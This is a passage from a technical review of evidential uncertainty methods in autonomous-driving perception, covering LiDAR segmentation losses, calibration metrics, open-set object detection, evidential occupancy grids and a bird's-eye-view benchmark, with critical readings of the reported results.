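Turacan and colleagues compared the losses under controlled conditions in their 2026 LiDAR study. Their three datasets were SemanticKITTI, recorded in suburbs; SemanticTHAB, recorded in a city; and Panoptic-CUDAL, recorded on rural roads in the rain. They unrolled each scan into an image with roughly one pixel per laser ray. On each dataset, they trained two networks, the older SalsaNext and a newer one by Reichert and colleagues. They trained each network with softmax, with each of the three evidential losses, and with their own method, Invascal. The marginal likelihood and squared error versions included the KL term, on the LiDAR schedule described above, and the expected cross-entropy version did not.

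These are the results for SalsaNext on SemanticKITTI, in per cent:

| Training | Person IoU | Bicycle IoU | Car IoU | Truck IoU | Mean IoU | ECE | Entropy-based error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 63.7 | 32.2 | 95.5 | 81.2 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Marginal likelihood + KL | 36.0 | 2.1 | 95.8 | 62.7 | 50.6 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Expected cross-entropy | 39.9 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 0.0 | 47.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
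| Squared error + KL | 3.7 | 0.0 | 95.4 | 60.9 | 46.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Invascal | 63.5 | 41.1 | 95.2 | 75.6 | 59.0 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

With squared error and KL, the network no longer found any bicycles and missed almost all pedestrians, even though its ECE improved from 6.0 to 2.5. Mean IoU, which counts every class equally, fell by 13.2 points. Because there are roughly twenty classes, the losses on pedestrians, bicycles and trucks account for only about 6 of those points, so other classes must have got worse too. Cars, which are common, were unaffected.

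The loss of person IoU varied with the network and the dataset. With the newer network on SemanticKITTI, squared error again cut person IoU sharply, from 53.1 to 7.7 per cent, while ECE fell from 6.3 to 1.3. The marginal likelihood caused no such drop there and had a higher mean IoU than softmax, 55.5 against 52.9. On SemanticTHAB, squared error cut person IoU from 72.6 to 13.3 with SalsaNext but only from 71.4 to 70.5 with the newer network.

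Turacan and colleagues report one figure per setting, without the spread over several training runs. On Panoptic-CUDAL, the two networks have identical calibration scores (ECE and entropy-based error) for four of the five versions, which looks like a copying error. SalsaNext's scores there agree with a separate experiment in the same paper, so the newer network's scores are probably the doubtful ones.

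### Why calibration improved as pedestrians disappeared

ECE averages over all points, so errors on pedestrians, who account for few of them, have little effect on it. Suppose 300 of a scan's 100,000 points belong to pedestrians. A softmax network labels 92,000 points correctly with an average confidence of 98 per cent. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is 6 percentage points. A second network misses every pedestrian and labels 91,800 points correctly, but its average confidence is 94 per cent, so its ECE is only 2.2 percentage points under the same assumption. Even if it labels all 300 pedestrian points "building" with complete confidence, they can add at most 0.3 percentage points to the ECE. By contrast, mean IoU over twenty classes would fall by more than 3 percentage points if person IoU dropped from 64 per cent to zero.

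Confidence is lower because every class starts with a prior count of one. With twenty classes, 100 units of evidence for road and none for any other class give road a probability of 101/120, or 0.84. The KL term limits the evidence, which keeps confidence from rising much further. Softmax networks tend to be overconfident on road and buildings, so lowering their confidence brings it closer to accuracy on most of the scan. With the newer network on SemanticKITTI, adding the KL term cut ECE from 4.8 to 3.3 for the marginal likelihood loss and from 3.8 to 1.3 for the squared error loss.

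The prior counts also help explain why squared error had the worst entropy-based error in the table. In the road example, the other nineteen classes each keep a probability of 0.008, which raises the normalised entropy to 0.30. This gives an entropy-based error of 14 points even when confidence is perfectly calibrated. Because of this flaw in the measure, described earlier, a high value does not by itself mean that the uncertainty is useless.

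The cause of the missing pedestrians is less clear. Turacan and colleagues partly blame the KL term, which is plausible because it penalises pedestrian evidence on every pixel that shows something else, while only the few pedestrian pixels encourage that evidence. But the expected cross-entropy version had no KL term and still missed every bicycle and truck. For the other two losses, they report the ECE without the KL term but not the IoU, so the comparison does not isolate the term's effect on accuracy.

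The Lovász loss may matter as much. The softmax version and Invascal both used it, but the description of the three evidential versions does not mention it. The LiDAR network of Sirohi and colleagues combined the marginal likelihood with the same KL schedule on SemanticKITTI, but added a Lovász loss for the last five passes. Its PQ, before any refinement, was 55 per cent for persons and 52 per cent for bicycles. This is not a clean test, because the network has a different design and PQ is not IoU, but it suggests that a network with an evidential output layer can still segment pedestrians when something in the training protects small classes.

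### Separating the class from the amount of evidence

In a standard evidential network, the same outputs determine both the predicted class and the total evidence, so a loss that limits evidence can also change the prediction. Invascal uses a separate small output branch for each. The preference head is an ordinary softmax classifier with probabilities πₖ, and the strength head outputs a single non-negative number s for each pixel. The evidence for class k is s × πₖ.

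Turacan and colleagues give an example with three classes and preferences of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If the strength s is 1, the Dirichlet parameters are 1.90, 1.09 and 1.01, the class probabilities are 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25, and the vacuity is 0.75. If s is 30, the probabilities are about 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04, and the vacuity is 0.09. Changing the strength can make a prediction more or less cautious but can't change which class is most probable.

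For each training pixel, the strength head's target vacuity is one minus the probability that the preference head gave to the correct class, with that probability capped at 0.99. If the probability was 0.6, the target vacuity is 0.4, which with three classes means s = 4.5. The cap stops the strength from growing without limit on easy pixels. The standard method relies on the KL term for this. The strength loss does not update the preference head, which trains with the same loss as the softmax version.

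This protects accuracy but changes what vacuity means. Like ConfidNet in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, the strength head estimates the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class, but it expresses this estimate as evidence. Suppose a distant shape is equally likely to be a car or a truck, and the preference head gives each a probability of 0.5. The target vacuity is then 0.5, however many such shapes the training data contain. If they contain many, vacuity in the original sense should be low, because the evidence is ample but conflicting. A high vacuity from Invascal therefore predicts an error but does not show whether the cause is ambiguity or ignorance.

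Mean IoU, averaged over all datasets and networks, was 53.5 per cent with Invascal and 53.4 with softmax. Invascal had a lower ECE than softmax in every case, but on SemanticKITTI its ECE was higher than with the marginal likelihood, at 4.6 against 3.3 for SalsaNext and 4.1 against 3.3 for the newer network. The strongest argument for Invascal is that it improves calibration without reducing accuracy on pedestrians.

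A cheaper way to get part of that benefit is temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on separate data. The predicted class stays the same, but the probabilities become less extreme. Turacan and colleagues compared it with Invascal and MC dropout on Panoptic-CUDAL, using SalsaNext. They fitted the number on a quarter of the validation scans and tested every method on the rest:

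| Method | ECE (%) | Entropy-based error (%) | ECE for persons (%) | Scans per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.8 | 4.9 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 3.7 | 3.3 | 57.5 | 71.3 |
| MC dropout, 50 passes | 3.9 | 4.1 | 54.5 | 3.6 |
| Invascal | 2.8 | 1.7 | 54.2 | 64.9 |

Invascal had the best overall calibration, but its ECE was about one point lower than that of temperature scaling, which needs no retraining and does not affect speed. Every method had a calibration error of more than 50 points for persons. This error is not visible in an overall ECE of 2.8, and a planner that relied on the stated confidence for pedestrians would be using badly wrong values.

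These experiments test calibration on the kind of data the networks were trained on. Panoptic-CUDAL's training scans also include rain, so the rain does not count as a shift in weather. Turacan and colleagues leave detecting unfamiliar objects to future work. They report neither error AUROC nor selective risk, so a user cannot tell how many mistakes a threshold on the uncertainty would catch.

### Calibration for whole objects

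The camera study by Sirohi and colleagues introduced a panoptic calibration error to stop roads and buildings from dominating the average. This metric compares confidence with accuracy inside each predicted object or region, then averages over all of them, so a small sign counts as much as the road. For this metric, an evidential network's confidence is one minus its vacuity.

On Cityscapes this error was 19.3 per cent for the evidential network, 24.2 for EfficientPS with temperature scaling and 25.9 for plain EfficientPS. PQ was 63.7, 62.9 and 63.0, in the same order. The calibration comparison is not entirely even, because it uses normalised entropy for plain EfficientPS and the highest class probability for the temperature-scaled version. On ordinary ECE, which uses the highest class probability for every method, EfficientPS with temperature scaling did slightly better than the evidential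 network (4.5 against 5.3).

The LiDAR version averages the error over classes instead, because objects in a sparse scan contain few points. On the SemanticKITTI validation scans, the evidential network of Sirohi and colleagues had a panoptic calibration error of 11.5 per cent, compared with 16.6 per cent for Panoptic-PolarNet, the network it was built on, and 12.9 per cent for the best temperature-scaled alternative. Its panoptic quality was 58.0, slightly below Panoptic-PolarNet's 58.5.

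That network also used its uncertainty to correct mistakes. It sent the 20,000 most uncertain points of each scan through an extra layer that works on individual points, and it relabelled points with a class probability below 0.4 by a vote among their five nearest neighbours. PQ rose for small classes, from 55.0 to 57.5 per cent for persons and from 51.8 to 53.4 per cent for bicycles.

However, the corrections made calibration worse because the corrected network was slightly overconfident. The calibration error over all points rose from 2.7 to 7.1 per cent, and the panoptic calibration error rose from 10.4 to 11.5 per cent. The study's headline score, which multiplies PQ by one minus the panoptic calibration error, was 51.4 with and without the corrections, so that score alone shows neither the gain in PQ nor the loss in calibration. Adding such a step requires recalibrating the network and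 choosing the rejection threshold again.

### Another country, other weather

In the camera study, Sirohi and colleagues also tested the networks on a real shift in data. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, which comes mostly from German cities, and ran them on the Indian Driving dataset without further tuning. The Indian roads often lack lane markings and pavements, and they carry vehicles that Cityscapes does not contain, such as auto-rickshaws.

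| Calibration error (%) | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, India | Panoptic, Cityscapes | Panoptic, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientPS | 12.3 | 19.7 | 25.9 | 40.0 |
| EfficientPS with temperature scaling | 4.5 | 11.5 | 24.2 | 35.7 |
| Evidential network | 5.3 | 5.7 | 19.3 | 33.0 |

The evidential network's ECE hardly changed, while that of the temperature-scaled network more than doubled. The single temperature fitted on German streets could not account for the extra errors on Indian ones. The evidential network's confidence fell roughly in line with its accuracy. This is the best evidence in these studies that evidential uncertainty can stay calibrated in a new location.

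The evidential network's panoptic calibration error rose by almost 14 points, slightly more than the temperature-scaled network's, so calibration inside objects deteriorated badly for both. Sirohi and colleagues do not report accuracy on the Indian images, and a network can have a low ECE even when it has become nearly useless. They also do not measure whether uncertainty is higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. Their example images show high uncertainty for a school bus, auto-rickshaws and the unpaved edge of a road, but a handful of images cannot establish a detection rate. The test also dates from 2022 and uses only one pair of datasets.

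Hammam and colleagues tested their Cityscapes-trained networks on KITTI, which was recorded with a different camera. With the smaller of their two networks, mean IoU fell from 69.1 to 51.3 per cent for their Dirichlet method and from 65.2 to 47.6 per cent for softmax. The Dirichlet method still scored about four points higher, but both methods lost about 18 points even though both datasets are German.

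Combining sensors might help in bad weather, because a LiDAR does not depend on daylight and a camera supplies colour and texture. *Intelligent vehicles semantic segmentation using evidential deep learning* (Giurgi, Geletu et al., 2025) merges camera and LiDAR data inside one network and replaces the network's decision stage with belief functions, which can assign support to "unknown" as well as to a class. The paper reports more precise segmentation on KITTI. The design is partly intended for varied weather, but a result on KITTI alone does not show that the belief functions recognise a blinded camera or a LiDAR scattered by fog.

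*Fusion of neural networks, for LIDAR-based evidential road mapping* (Capellier, Davoine and colleagues, 2021) treats neural networks' road detections in successive LiDAR scans as evidence and accumulates it over time, so that the estimate of where the road is does not depend on any single scan.

None of these studies trains an evidential segmentation network in clear daytime conditions and then measures its uncertainty in fog, in snow or at night. A buyer who needs the system to work in winter would have to commission that test.

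### Objects the network has never seen

A vehicle also needs to notice objects that belong to none of its classes. The direct approach, used by the earlier LiDAR method OWL, is to label some of these objects "other" in the training data and teach the network an additional class. This works well for the kinds of object labelled "other", but a new kind may not resemble any of them.

Mohan, Hindel and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation Guided by Uncertainty-Aware Learning*, use the same labels differently. Their network, ULOPS, has no "other" class. It trains with the expected cross-entropy on known classes and learns to be uncertain about the unknown examples through three additional losses:

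- The uniform evidence loss pushes every Dirichlet parameter of an unknown point towards 1, which means zero evidence.

- The adaptive loss widens the gap between the average uncertainty of unknown and known points, measured against the spread among the known ones.

- The contrastive loss takes pairs of points, one known and one unknown, and penalises the network unless the unknown one is more uncertain by a set margin.

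The method labels points above an uncertainty threshold as unknown and clusters them into objects. The printed formula for uncertainty is S/K, which grows with evidence, but the text describes uncertainty as falling with evidence. The intended formula is presumably K/S, the usual definition of vacuity.

Mohan and colleagues trained on SemanticKITTI and tested on KITTI-360, which was recorded with the same sensors in other districts of the same city. They measured unknown quality (UQ), which reflects how many unknown objects the network finds and how well it outlines them. When the unknown objects in the test included kinds that had been labelled unknown in training, ULOPS was only slightly ahead of OWL, with a UQ of 38.6 per cent against 36.3. When they removed these shared kinds, such as bicycles, poles and traffic signs, OWL fell to 23.1 but ULOPS fell only to 35.3. High uncertainty therefore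 carried over to new kinds of object much better than an "other" class did.

The evidential output did well even without labelled unknowns. In the stricter test, with the rest of the network unchanged, UQ was 0.5 per cent for softmax, 5.6 and 14.6 for two methods that estimate uncertainty from distances between internal features, and 27.9 for the Dirichlet version. The three additional losses raised it to 35.3. These results support the claim that low evidence indicates unfamiliar objects, although the comparison may put softmax at a disadvantage, because UQ depends on the threshold and a rule that suits vacuity may not suit softmax scores. An AUROC would show how much of the difference comes from the ranking of the scores.

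On nuScenes, a larger urban dataset, the training unknowns were barriers, traffic cones and trailers, and the test unknowns included buses, construction vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles. ULOPS reached a UQ of 27.3 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for OWL. It found 30.6 per cent of the unknown objects, compared with 20.7 per cent for OWL. Because ULOPS missed more than two thirds of the unknown objects, it cannot be a vehicle's only protection against them. The published scores also do not include a direct count of false alarms.

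ULOPS flags points whose uncertainty is at least three standard deviations above the mean. If the mean and standard deviation come from the current scan, as Mohan and colleagues imply by calling the threshold adaptive, ULOPS can never flag more than a tenth of the points, by Cantelli's inequality. That limit is adequate for an isolated object, such as a sofa on an ordinary road. In heavy snow, however, most of the scan may be unreliable, but the mean would rise too and ULOPS would still treat most of the points as known.

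Hammam and colleagues tackled the same task for cameras without labelling any unknown objects. Their network flags an object when the object's average Dirichlet strength is low, and uses predictive entropy to measure confidence in the class of everything else. During training, the target for a correctly classified pixel puts all the probability on the right class, while the target for a misclassified pixel spreads it equally across the classes. The loss is the likelihood of that target under the predicted Dirichlet, with no KL term.

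A Dirichlet fits a single target best when it is tightly concentrated around that target. On a misclassified pixel, this loss therefore favours parameters like (50, 50, 50), with high entropy and high strength, over (1, 1, 1). This keeps confusion between known classes from being mistaken for ignorance, as the two-score design requires. Training also raises the strength on all familiar pixels, but nothing in this loss lowers it on unfamiliar ones, so the method depends on the strength staying low by itself when an object is new.

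Hammam and colleagues tested this on Lost and Found, a set of photographs of real objects lying on the road, and report better results than with earlier Dirichlet methods. They set the strength threshold by hand at 60 per cent, the level that best separated known from unknown objects, so performance could be lower with a threshold fixed in advance.

Their network also contains a layer that adds random variation to its internal features to prevent overconfidence. In the follow-up thesis *Uncertainty Modelling and Out-of-Domain Identification for Object Detection in Automated Driving*, Hammam (2026) credits the Dirichlet layer with reducing overconfident misclassifications, but attributes the effective identification of unknown objects to the combination of the two layers. The evidential output layer alone may therefore not achieve the same result.

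## Top-down maps and occupancy grids

Segmentation locates a pedestrian in an image, but a planner needs the pedestrian's position on the road. Perception software therefore also builds top-down maps, which divide the ground around the vehicle into small cells. The oldest kind is the occupancy grid, which records whether each cell contains an obstacle. Newer bird's-eye-view (BEV) networks compute a map of vehicles or drivable road directly from several cameras.

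Top-down maps have to represent missing measurements, because walls and parked lorries hide much of the ground around a car from its sensors. In a photograph, by contrast, every pixel holds some information.

### Why "unknown" differs from a probability of 0.5

An occupancy grid usually stores one number per cell, the probability that the cell is occupied. A value of 0.5 means that occupancy is unknown, as *Towards Inverse Sensor Mapping in Agriculture* (2018) explains. But a cell can also reach 0.5 after ten readings that indicate an obstacle and ten equally strong ones that indicate free space. An unmeasured cell may only need a better view, while contradictory readings may come from a cyclist riding through the cell.

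Each cell in an evidential grid stores three beliefs that add up to one: occupied, free and unknown. An unmeasured cell holds (0, 0, 1), and a cell with strong, evenly divided evidence approaches (0.5, 0.5, 0). Pagac, Nebot and Durrant-Whyte described evidential map-building for autonomous vehicles in 1998, twenty years before Sensoy and colleagues published their training method for neural networks.

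These beliefs correspond to a Dirichlet distribution with two classes. The unknown belief is the vacuity, 2/S, so a value of 0.3 means that S is 6.7 and the cell has 4.7 units of evidence. The probability of occupancy is the belief in "occupied" plus half of the unknown belief.

### Combining readings that disagree

Suppose two sensors measure the same cell. Sensor A gives 0.6 for occupied, 0.1 for free and 0.3 for unknown, and sensor B gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine them, multiplies every belief of A by every belief of B and sorts the products:

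- Occupied collects the products in which both sensors support "occupied", or one does and the other is unknown: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36.
- Free collects the matching products for "free", which add up to 0.23.
- Unknown is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- Conflict is what remains, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.32.

The rule discards the conflict and divides the other three numbers by 0.68 so they add up to one again. This gives 0.53 for occupied, 0.34 for free and 0.13 for unknown.

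The unknown belief has fallen from 0.3 to 0.13, although the sensors disagreed. Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020), in *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, prove that Dempster's rule never raises the unknown belief above that of either sensor. The combined unknown belief is A's multiplied by B's, divided by one minus the conflict. The conflict cannot exceed the belief that B assigns to "occupied" and "free" together, so the divisor is at least B's unknown belief and the result is at most A's.

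One way to deal with this is Yager's rule, which uses the same products but adds the conflict to "unknown". Another is discounting, which reduces a less reliable sensor's influence before the beliefs are combined. It multiplies that sensor's beliefs in "occupied" and "free" by a factor below one and moves the belief this removes to "unknown". The table shows each method's result for the example.

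| | Occupied | Free | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Sensor B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Yager's rule | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Dempster's rule, B discounted by half | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The conflict can also help detect moving objects, and Moras, Cherfaoui and Bonnifait used it for this in 2011. When a car drives into a cell that was free a moment ago, the new readings contradict the old ones. Under Yager's rule, the software has to store the conflict separately to keep this information, because a contested cell otherwise resembles one that the sensors barely measured.

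### Predicting the beliefs from radar

An inverse sensor model converts sensor readings into beliefs about grid cells. Hand-built models use geometry to mark the space between the sensor and a detected object as free and the detection as occupied, leaving everything behind it unknown. In their LiDAR model, Bauer and colleagues assign a belief of 0.5 to "occupied" at a detection but only 0.05 to "free" along the ray. About fourteen rays passing through a cell therefore reduce its unknown belief as much as one detection does.

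Geometric methods work less well for radar, which is robust to weather but returns sparse, noisy points, some from signals that bounced off several surfaces. *A Simulation-based End-to-End Learning Framework for Evidential Occupancy Grid Mapping* (2021) describes a deep inverse sensor model, which replaces the geometry with a neural network that predicts the grid from the measurements. Such a network can use all the detections together to estimate occupancy in the areas between them.

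Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2019), in *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation*, trained an evidential network on data from four radars at the corners of a car. The network outputs evidence for "free" and "occupied" in each cell of a 128 × 128 grid. To make the labels, they combined scans from a roof-mounted LiDAR over the drive into one large map, then cut out the patch around the car for each radar image. A cell hidden at that moment often has a label because the LiDAR measured it from further along the road. Cells that the LiDAR never measured are labelled unknown.

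The network therefore has direct labels for missing evidence, which image classifiers lack. However, training unknown cells with the squared-error loss and a target probability of 0.5 for each state rewards the network for predicting strong conflict instead of ignorance. Any equal split of evidence matches this target, which leaves only the variance term, 0.5/(S + 1). With no evidence, S is 2 and the loss is 0.17. With 50 units of evidence for each state, S is 102 and the loss is 0.005. Bauer and colleagues avoid this problem by training unknown cells with a separate loss, (1 − u)², which is zero only when there is no evidence.

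These labels also narrow the meaning of "unknown" to cells that the LiDAR could not measure. The network learns which arrangements of radar detections go with such cells, but the labels don't train it to output less evidence when it encounters a type of street or obstacle that was missing from the training drives.

Other projects divide unmeasured space differently. *Probably Unknown* (2018), a radar model that predicts ordinary probabilities, uses several LiDARs to label each cell as observed, partially observed or unobserved, which separates full occlusion from a limited field of view. *EvOcc*, a more recent framework for 3D maps, applies evidence theory to the labels themselves, so that gaps and contradictions in noisy LiDAR data remain visible in training. It reports labels at least 15.8 per cent more accurate than the baselines', measured by a version of mean IoU computed along sensor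 rays.

### What the caution cost

The 2019 study compared four radar models. The table gives the percentage of cells in view of the LiDAR that each model labelled correctly or wrongly. The cautious version runs the evidential network repeatedly with dropout and uses a low percentile of the evidence instead of the average.

| Model | Free, called free | Free, called occupied | Occupied, called occupied | Occupied, called free | Occupied, called unknown |
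|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 25 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 71 |
| Softmax, three classes | 76 | 16 | 71 | 17 | 12 |
| Evidential | 64 | 3 | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Evidential, cautious | 48 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 95 |

The most dangerous mistake is labelling an occupied cell free. The evidential network did this half as often as softmax, mainly because it labelled 72 per cent of occupied cells unknown. When it labelled an occupied cell either free or occupied, it was wrong 29 per cent of the time (8 out of 28), against 19 per cent for softmax. The order was reversed on free cells, where the evidential network was wrong 4 per cent of the time and softmax 17 per cent.

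A vehicle that does not enter unknown cells would be safer with the evidential network, but a softmax network with a stricter threshold might make it just as safe. A risk-coverage curve would show whether it does, but Bauer and colleagues do not provide one. All the images came from one route, so the study doesn't show how the network's beliefs would differ in another town.

In hidden areas, the evidential network labelled an even larger share of cells unknown, about nine tenths of both the free and the occupied ones. It correctly identified 10 per cent of free cells and 4 per cent of occupied cells.

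### Keeping guesses separate from measurements

Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume that successive readings are independent, but a network's predictions about hidden cells are not. Suppose that, based on the layout of a street, the network assigns a hidden cell a belief of 0.2 for "occupied" and 0.8 for "unknown". If the car waits at a traffic light while the network repeats this prediction ten times, either rule reduces the "unknown" belief to 0.8¹⁰, or 0.11, and raises the "occupied" belief to 0.89, even though no sensor has measured the cell.

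The 2020 study by Bauer and colleagues sets a limit below which the network's predictions cannot lower a cell's unknown belief, and it discounts each prediction according to how much it adds to the map. For example, if the limit is 0.30, a cell's unknown belief is 0.35, and a new, agreeing prediction has an unknown belief of 0.30, the discount factor is 0.20. The cell's unknown belief then falls to 0.30, after which further predictions have no effect.

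Only the geometric model, which uses actual detections, can push a cell's unknown belief below the limit. The software uses Dempster's rule to combine these detections, so a confirmed cell stays confirmed. It uses Yager's rule to combine the network's predictions, so a contradicted prediction returns to "unknown" before it changes to the other state. A planner can then compare a cell's unknown belief with the limit to tell whether a sensor has confirmed the cell or the network has only predicted its state.

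### A benchmark for maps computed from cameras

BEV networks also have to determine where each image feature lies on the ground. Estimating uncertainty in the camera image and then projecting it onto the map works badly. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, using simulated images containing unfamiliar animals, an evidential camera network and perfect information about how to map pixels to the ground. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of correct alarms over all detection rates. AUPR was 47 per cent in the images and 7 per cent on the map.

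The flagged regions may have been slightly too large and stretched by perspective. For a camera 1.5 metres above flat ground, a one-degree margin above the base of an animal 20 metres away covers six more metres of road behind it.

Their benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, therefore estimates uncertainty directly on the map. Each network receives images from cameras around the vehicle and labels every map cell as vehicle or background. In a separate test, the networks label drivable road instead of vehicles. On nuScenes, the map has 200 × 200 cells and covers 100 × 100 metres.

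The experiments used three datasets: nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore; Lyft, recorded in Palo Alto; and images from the driving simulator CARLA. They also used three network designs. Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS) estimates the depth of each image feature and uses that depth to place the feature on the map. The Cross-View Transformer (CVT) learns which parts of the images are relevant to each map cell. Simple-BEV projects points above each cell into the images and collects the features at those locations.

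The benchmark compares an evidential network with softmax entropy, an ensemble of three networks, MC dropout with ten passes, and the energy score. The energy score, −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), depends on the overall level of the raw outputs zₖ, which softmax discards. The evidential network uses ReLU and the expected cross-entropy loss. ReLU did worst in the comparison of activation functions described earlier, so the results may understate what evidential networks can do.

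To test detection of unfamiliar objects, Yu and colleagues removed every frame containing a motorcycle from the nuScenes and Lyft training data, then checked whether motorcycle cells had high uncertainty. In CARLA, they inserted deer into the scenes instead. Some versions could also train on examples of other unknown objects (pseudo-OOD), which were bicycles in the real datasets and bears, horses, cows and elephants in CARLA. A separate KL penalty pushed the evidence for these examples towards zero.

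### Errors and unfamiliar objects on the map

Without such examples, the standard evidential network's uncertainty scores separated errors from correct predictions less well than those of softmax trained with cross-entropy. This held in all seven combinations of dataset and design that Yu and colleagues tested for vehicles. With LSS on nuScenes, error AUROC was 0.82 for the evidential network and 0.91 for softmax. These scores are comparable because entropy and the highest class probability give the same ranking when there are only two classes. Vehicle IoU was similar, at 0.34 and 0.33 respectively, so accuracy doesn't explain the gap.

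Vacuity was also unreliable for detecting motorcycles and deer. The table gives the OOD AUROC, using entropy for softmax and vacuity for the evidential networks. "Examples" means training with pseudo-OOD objects, and the last column adds the new loss described below.

| Dataset and design | Softmax | Evidential | Energy, examples | Evidential, examples | New loss, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
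| nuScenes, LSS | 0.584 | 0.717 | 0.821 | 0.889 | 0.929 |
| nuScenes, CVT | 0.728 | 0.661 | 0.860 | 0.921 | 0.928 |
| nuScenes, Simple-BEV | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.838 | 0.914 | 0.845 |
| Lyft, LSS | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.757 | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Lyft, CVT | 0.795 | 0.717 | 0.761 | 0.913 | 0.936 |
| CARLA, LSS | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.908 | 0.889 | 0.960 |
| CARLA, CVT | 0.813 | 0.685 | 0.948 | 0.970 | 0.979 |

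When neither was trained with examples, the evidential network beat softmax entropy in only one of the seven rows. Ensembles and dropout, scored by how much their outputs disagreed, were often worse than chance. Training with examples made by far the biggest difference, and it helped evidential networks more than the energy score. On nuScenes with LSS, it raised the evidential network's AUPR from 0.00075 to 0.315, while the energy score's AUPR was still below 0.05.

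This detector would still raise far too many false alarms on its own. Motorcycles cover about 0.02 per cent of the nuScenes test cells, or 8 cells in a map of 40,000. With LSS and the new loss, the detector flags 22 per cent of familiar cells when set to catch 95 per cent of motorcycle cells. That is about 8,800 false alarms per map, covering about 2,200 square metres.

The result also depends on how closely the training examples resemble the unknown objects. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with less similar pairs, such as traffic cones and motorcycles as examples and barriers as the unknown object. AUPR for the full method fell in all four comparisons, for instance from 0.34 to 0.22 with LSS on nuScenes. Part of that drop may come from the number of unknown cells, which affects AUPR, but AUROC also fell in three of the four.

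The examples also helped softmax. When both kinds of network trained with them, softmax confidence from the energy models ranked errors better than the full evidential method in all seven combinations. For these maps, the best available design would use vacuity to find unfamiliar objects and a softmax network's confidence to find errors, which requires running two networks.

Evidential networks were as fast as softmax, at about 55 milliseconds per map with LSS, against 147 for the ensemble and 457 for dropout.

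### A loss that concentrates on difficult cells

As in road segmentation, easy background cells can outweigh the few that contain vehicles. The focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, reduces the influence of easy cells, because the factor (1 − p)^γ is close to zero when the correct class already has a high probability p. Yu and colleagues average this loss over the Dirichlet distribution and call the result uncertainty focal cross-entropy. For γ = 1 it comes to

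(1 − α*/S) × [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α*)],

with α* again standing for the parameter of the correct class. With γ = 0 it is the expected cross-entropy.

Under the expected cross-entropy, an easy background cell with α* = 39 and S = 40 has a loss of 0.026, and a missed vehicle cell with α* = 2 and S = 10 has a loss of 1.83, so the missed cell counts as much as 71 easy ones. With γ = 1, the losses are 0.0013 and 1.54, and the missed cell counts as much as 1,200 easy ones.

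The full method also multiplies each cell's loss by 1 + 64u, where u is the cell's vacuity in the previous training step. The multiplier is 65 for a cell without any evidence and about four for a cell with a vacuity of 0.05. This weighting is meant to reduce false alarms on familiar cells next to unknown objects, because those cells tended to end up with too little evidence.

With LSS on nuScenes and all other parts in place, replacing the expected cross-entropy with the new loss raised vehicle IoU from 0.339 to 0.356 and error AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91, and lowered ECE from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent.

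The gains with CVT are harder to attribute to the loss. Yu and colleagues set γ to only 0.05 for this model, which makes the missed cell in the example count as much as 83 easy cells instead of 71, yet IoU rose from 0.281 to 0.319. The benchmark used a learning rate four times higher for focal losses than for cross-entropy losses, which may account for part of the improvement.

Without examples of unknown objects, the new loss lowered the OOD AUROC in four of the seven combinations, including a drop from 0.72 to 0.52 on nuScenes with LSS.

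Background dominates the calibration scores here too, and even softmax had an ECE below 1 per cent for vehicles on nuScenes. For drivable road, which fills much more of the map, softmax had an ECE of 4.5 per cent with LSS, compared with 4.2 for the standard evidential network, 2.5 with the new loss and 1.6 for an ensemble. Chance also affects very small ECE values. In the main results, the full method with CVT had an ECE of 0.019 per cent, but its average over three training runs was 0.079.

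### Which of the shifts were real

The motorcycles in nuScenes and Lyft appear in real photographs, but they are only a held-out class, recorded with the same cameras and in the same cities as the training data. The deer are simulated. Yu and colleagues also break down the CARLA results by town and weather, but they do not describe any town or weather condition as held out from training. The benchmark does not include a real geographic test, which nuScenes would have allowed with training in Boston and testing in Singapore.

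Its closest approach to a change in conditions is nuScenes-C, which adds artificial snow, fog, blur and camera faults to the validation images. Yu and colleagues trained CVT on clean images, with pseudo-OOD examples, and tested it on the corrupted ones. These are the AUROC values for the heaviest snow:

| Method | Errors, clean | Errors, snow | Motorcycles, clean | Motorcycles, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
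| Energy model | 0.955 | 0.826 | 0.860 | 0.792 |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 0.919 | 0.580 | 0.921 | 0.604 |
| Evidential, full method | 0.934 | 0.754 | 0.928 | 0.676 |

Both evidential networks were better than the energy model at finding motorcycles in clean images but worse in snow, where the standard one could hardly rank its own errors. The full method still had the highest AUPR for motorcycles in snow (0.067, against 0.005 for the energy model), so its few strongest alarms were more often right.

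Heavy fog lowered the scores less, with the full method scoring 0.890 for errors and 0.823 for motorcycles. Yu and colleagues write that this method had the best AUROC for errors in 14 of the 21 corrupted conditions, but in their printed values the energy model is ahead in 13. They do not report IoU with these scores, so readers cannot tell how much of the map was still usable.

### Maps that use the uncertainty

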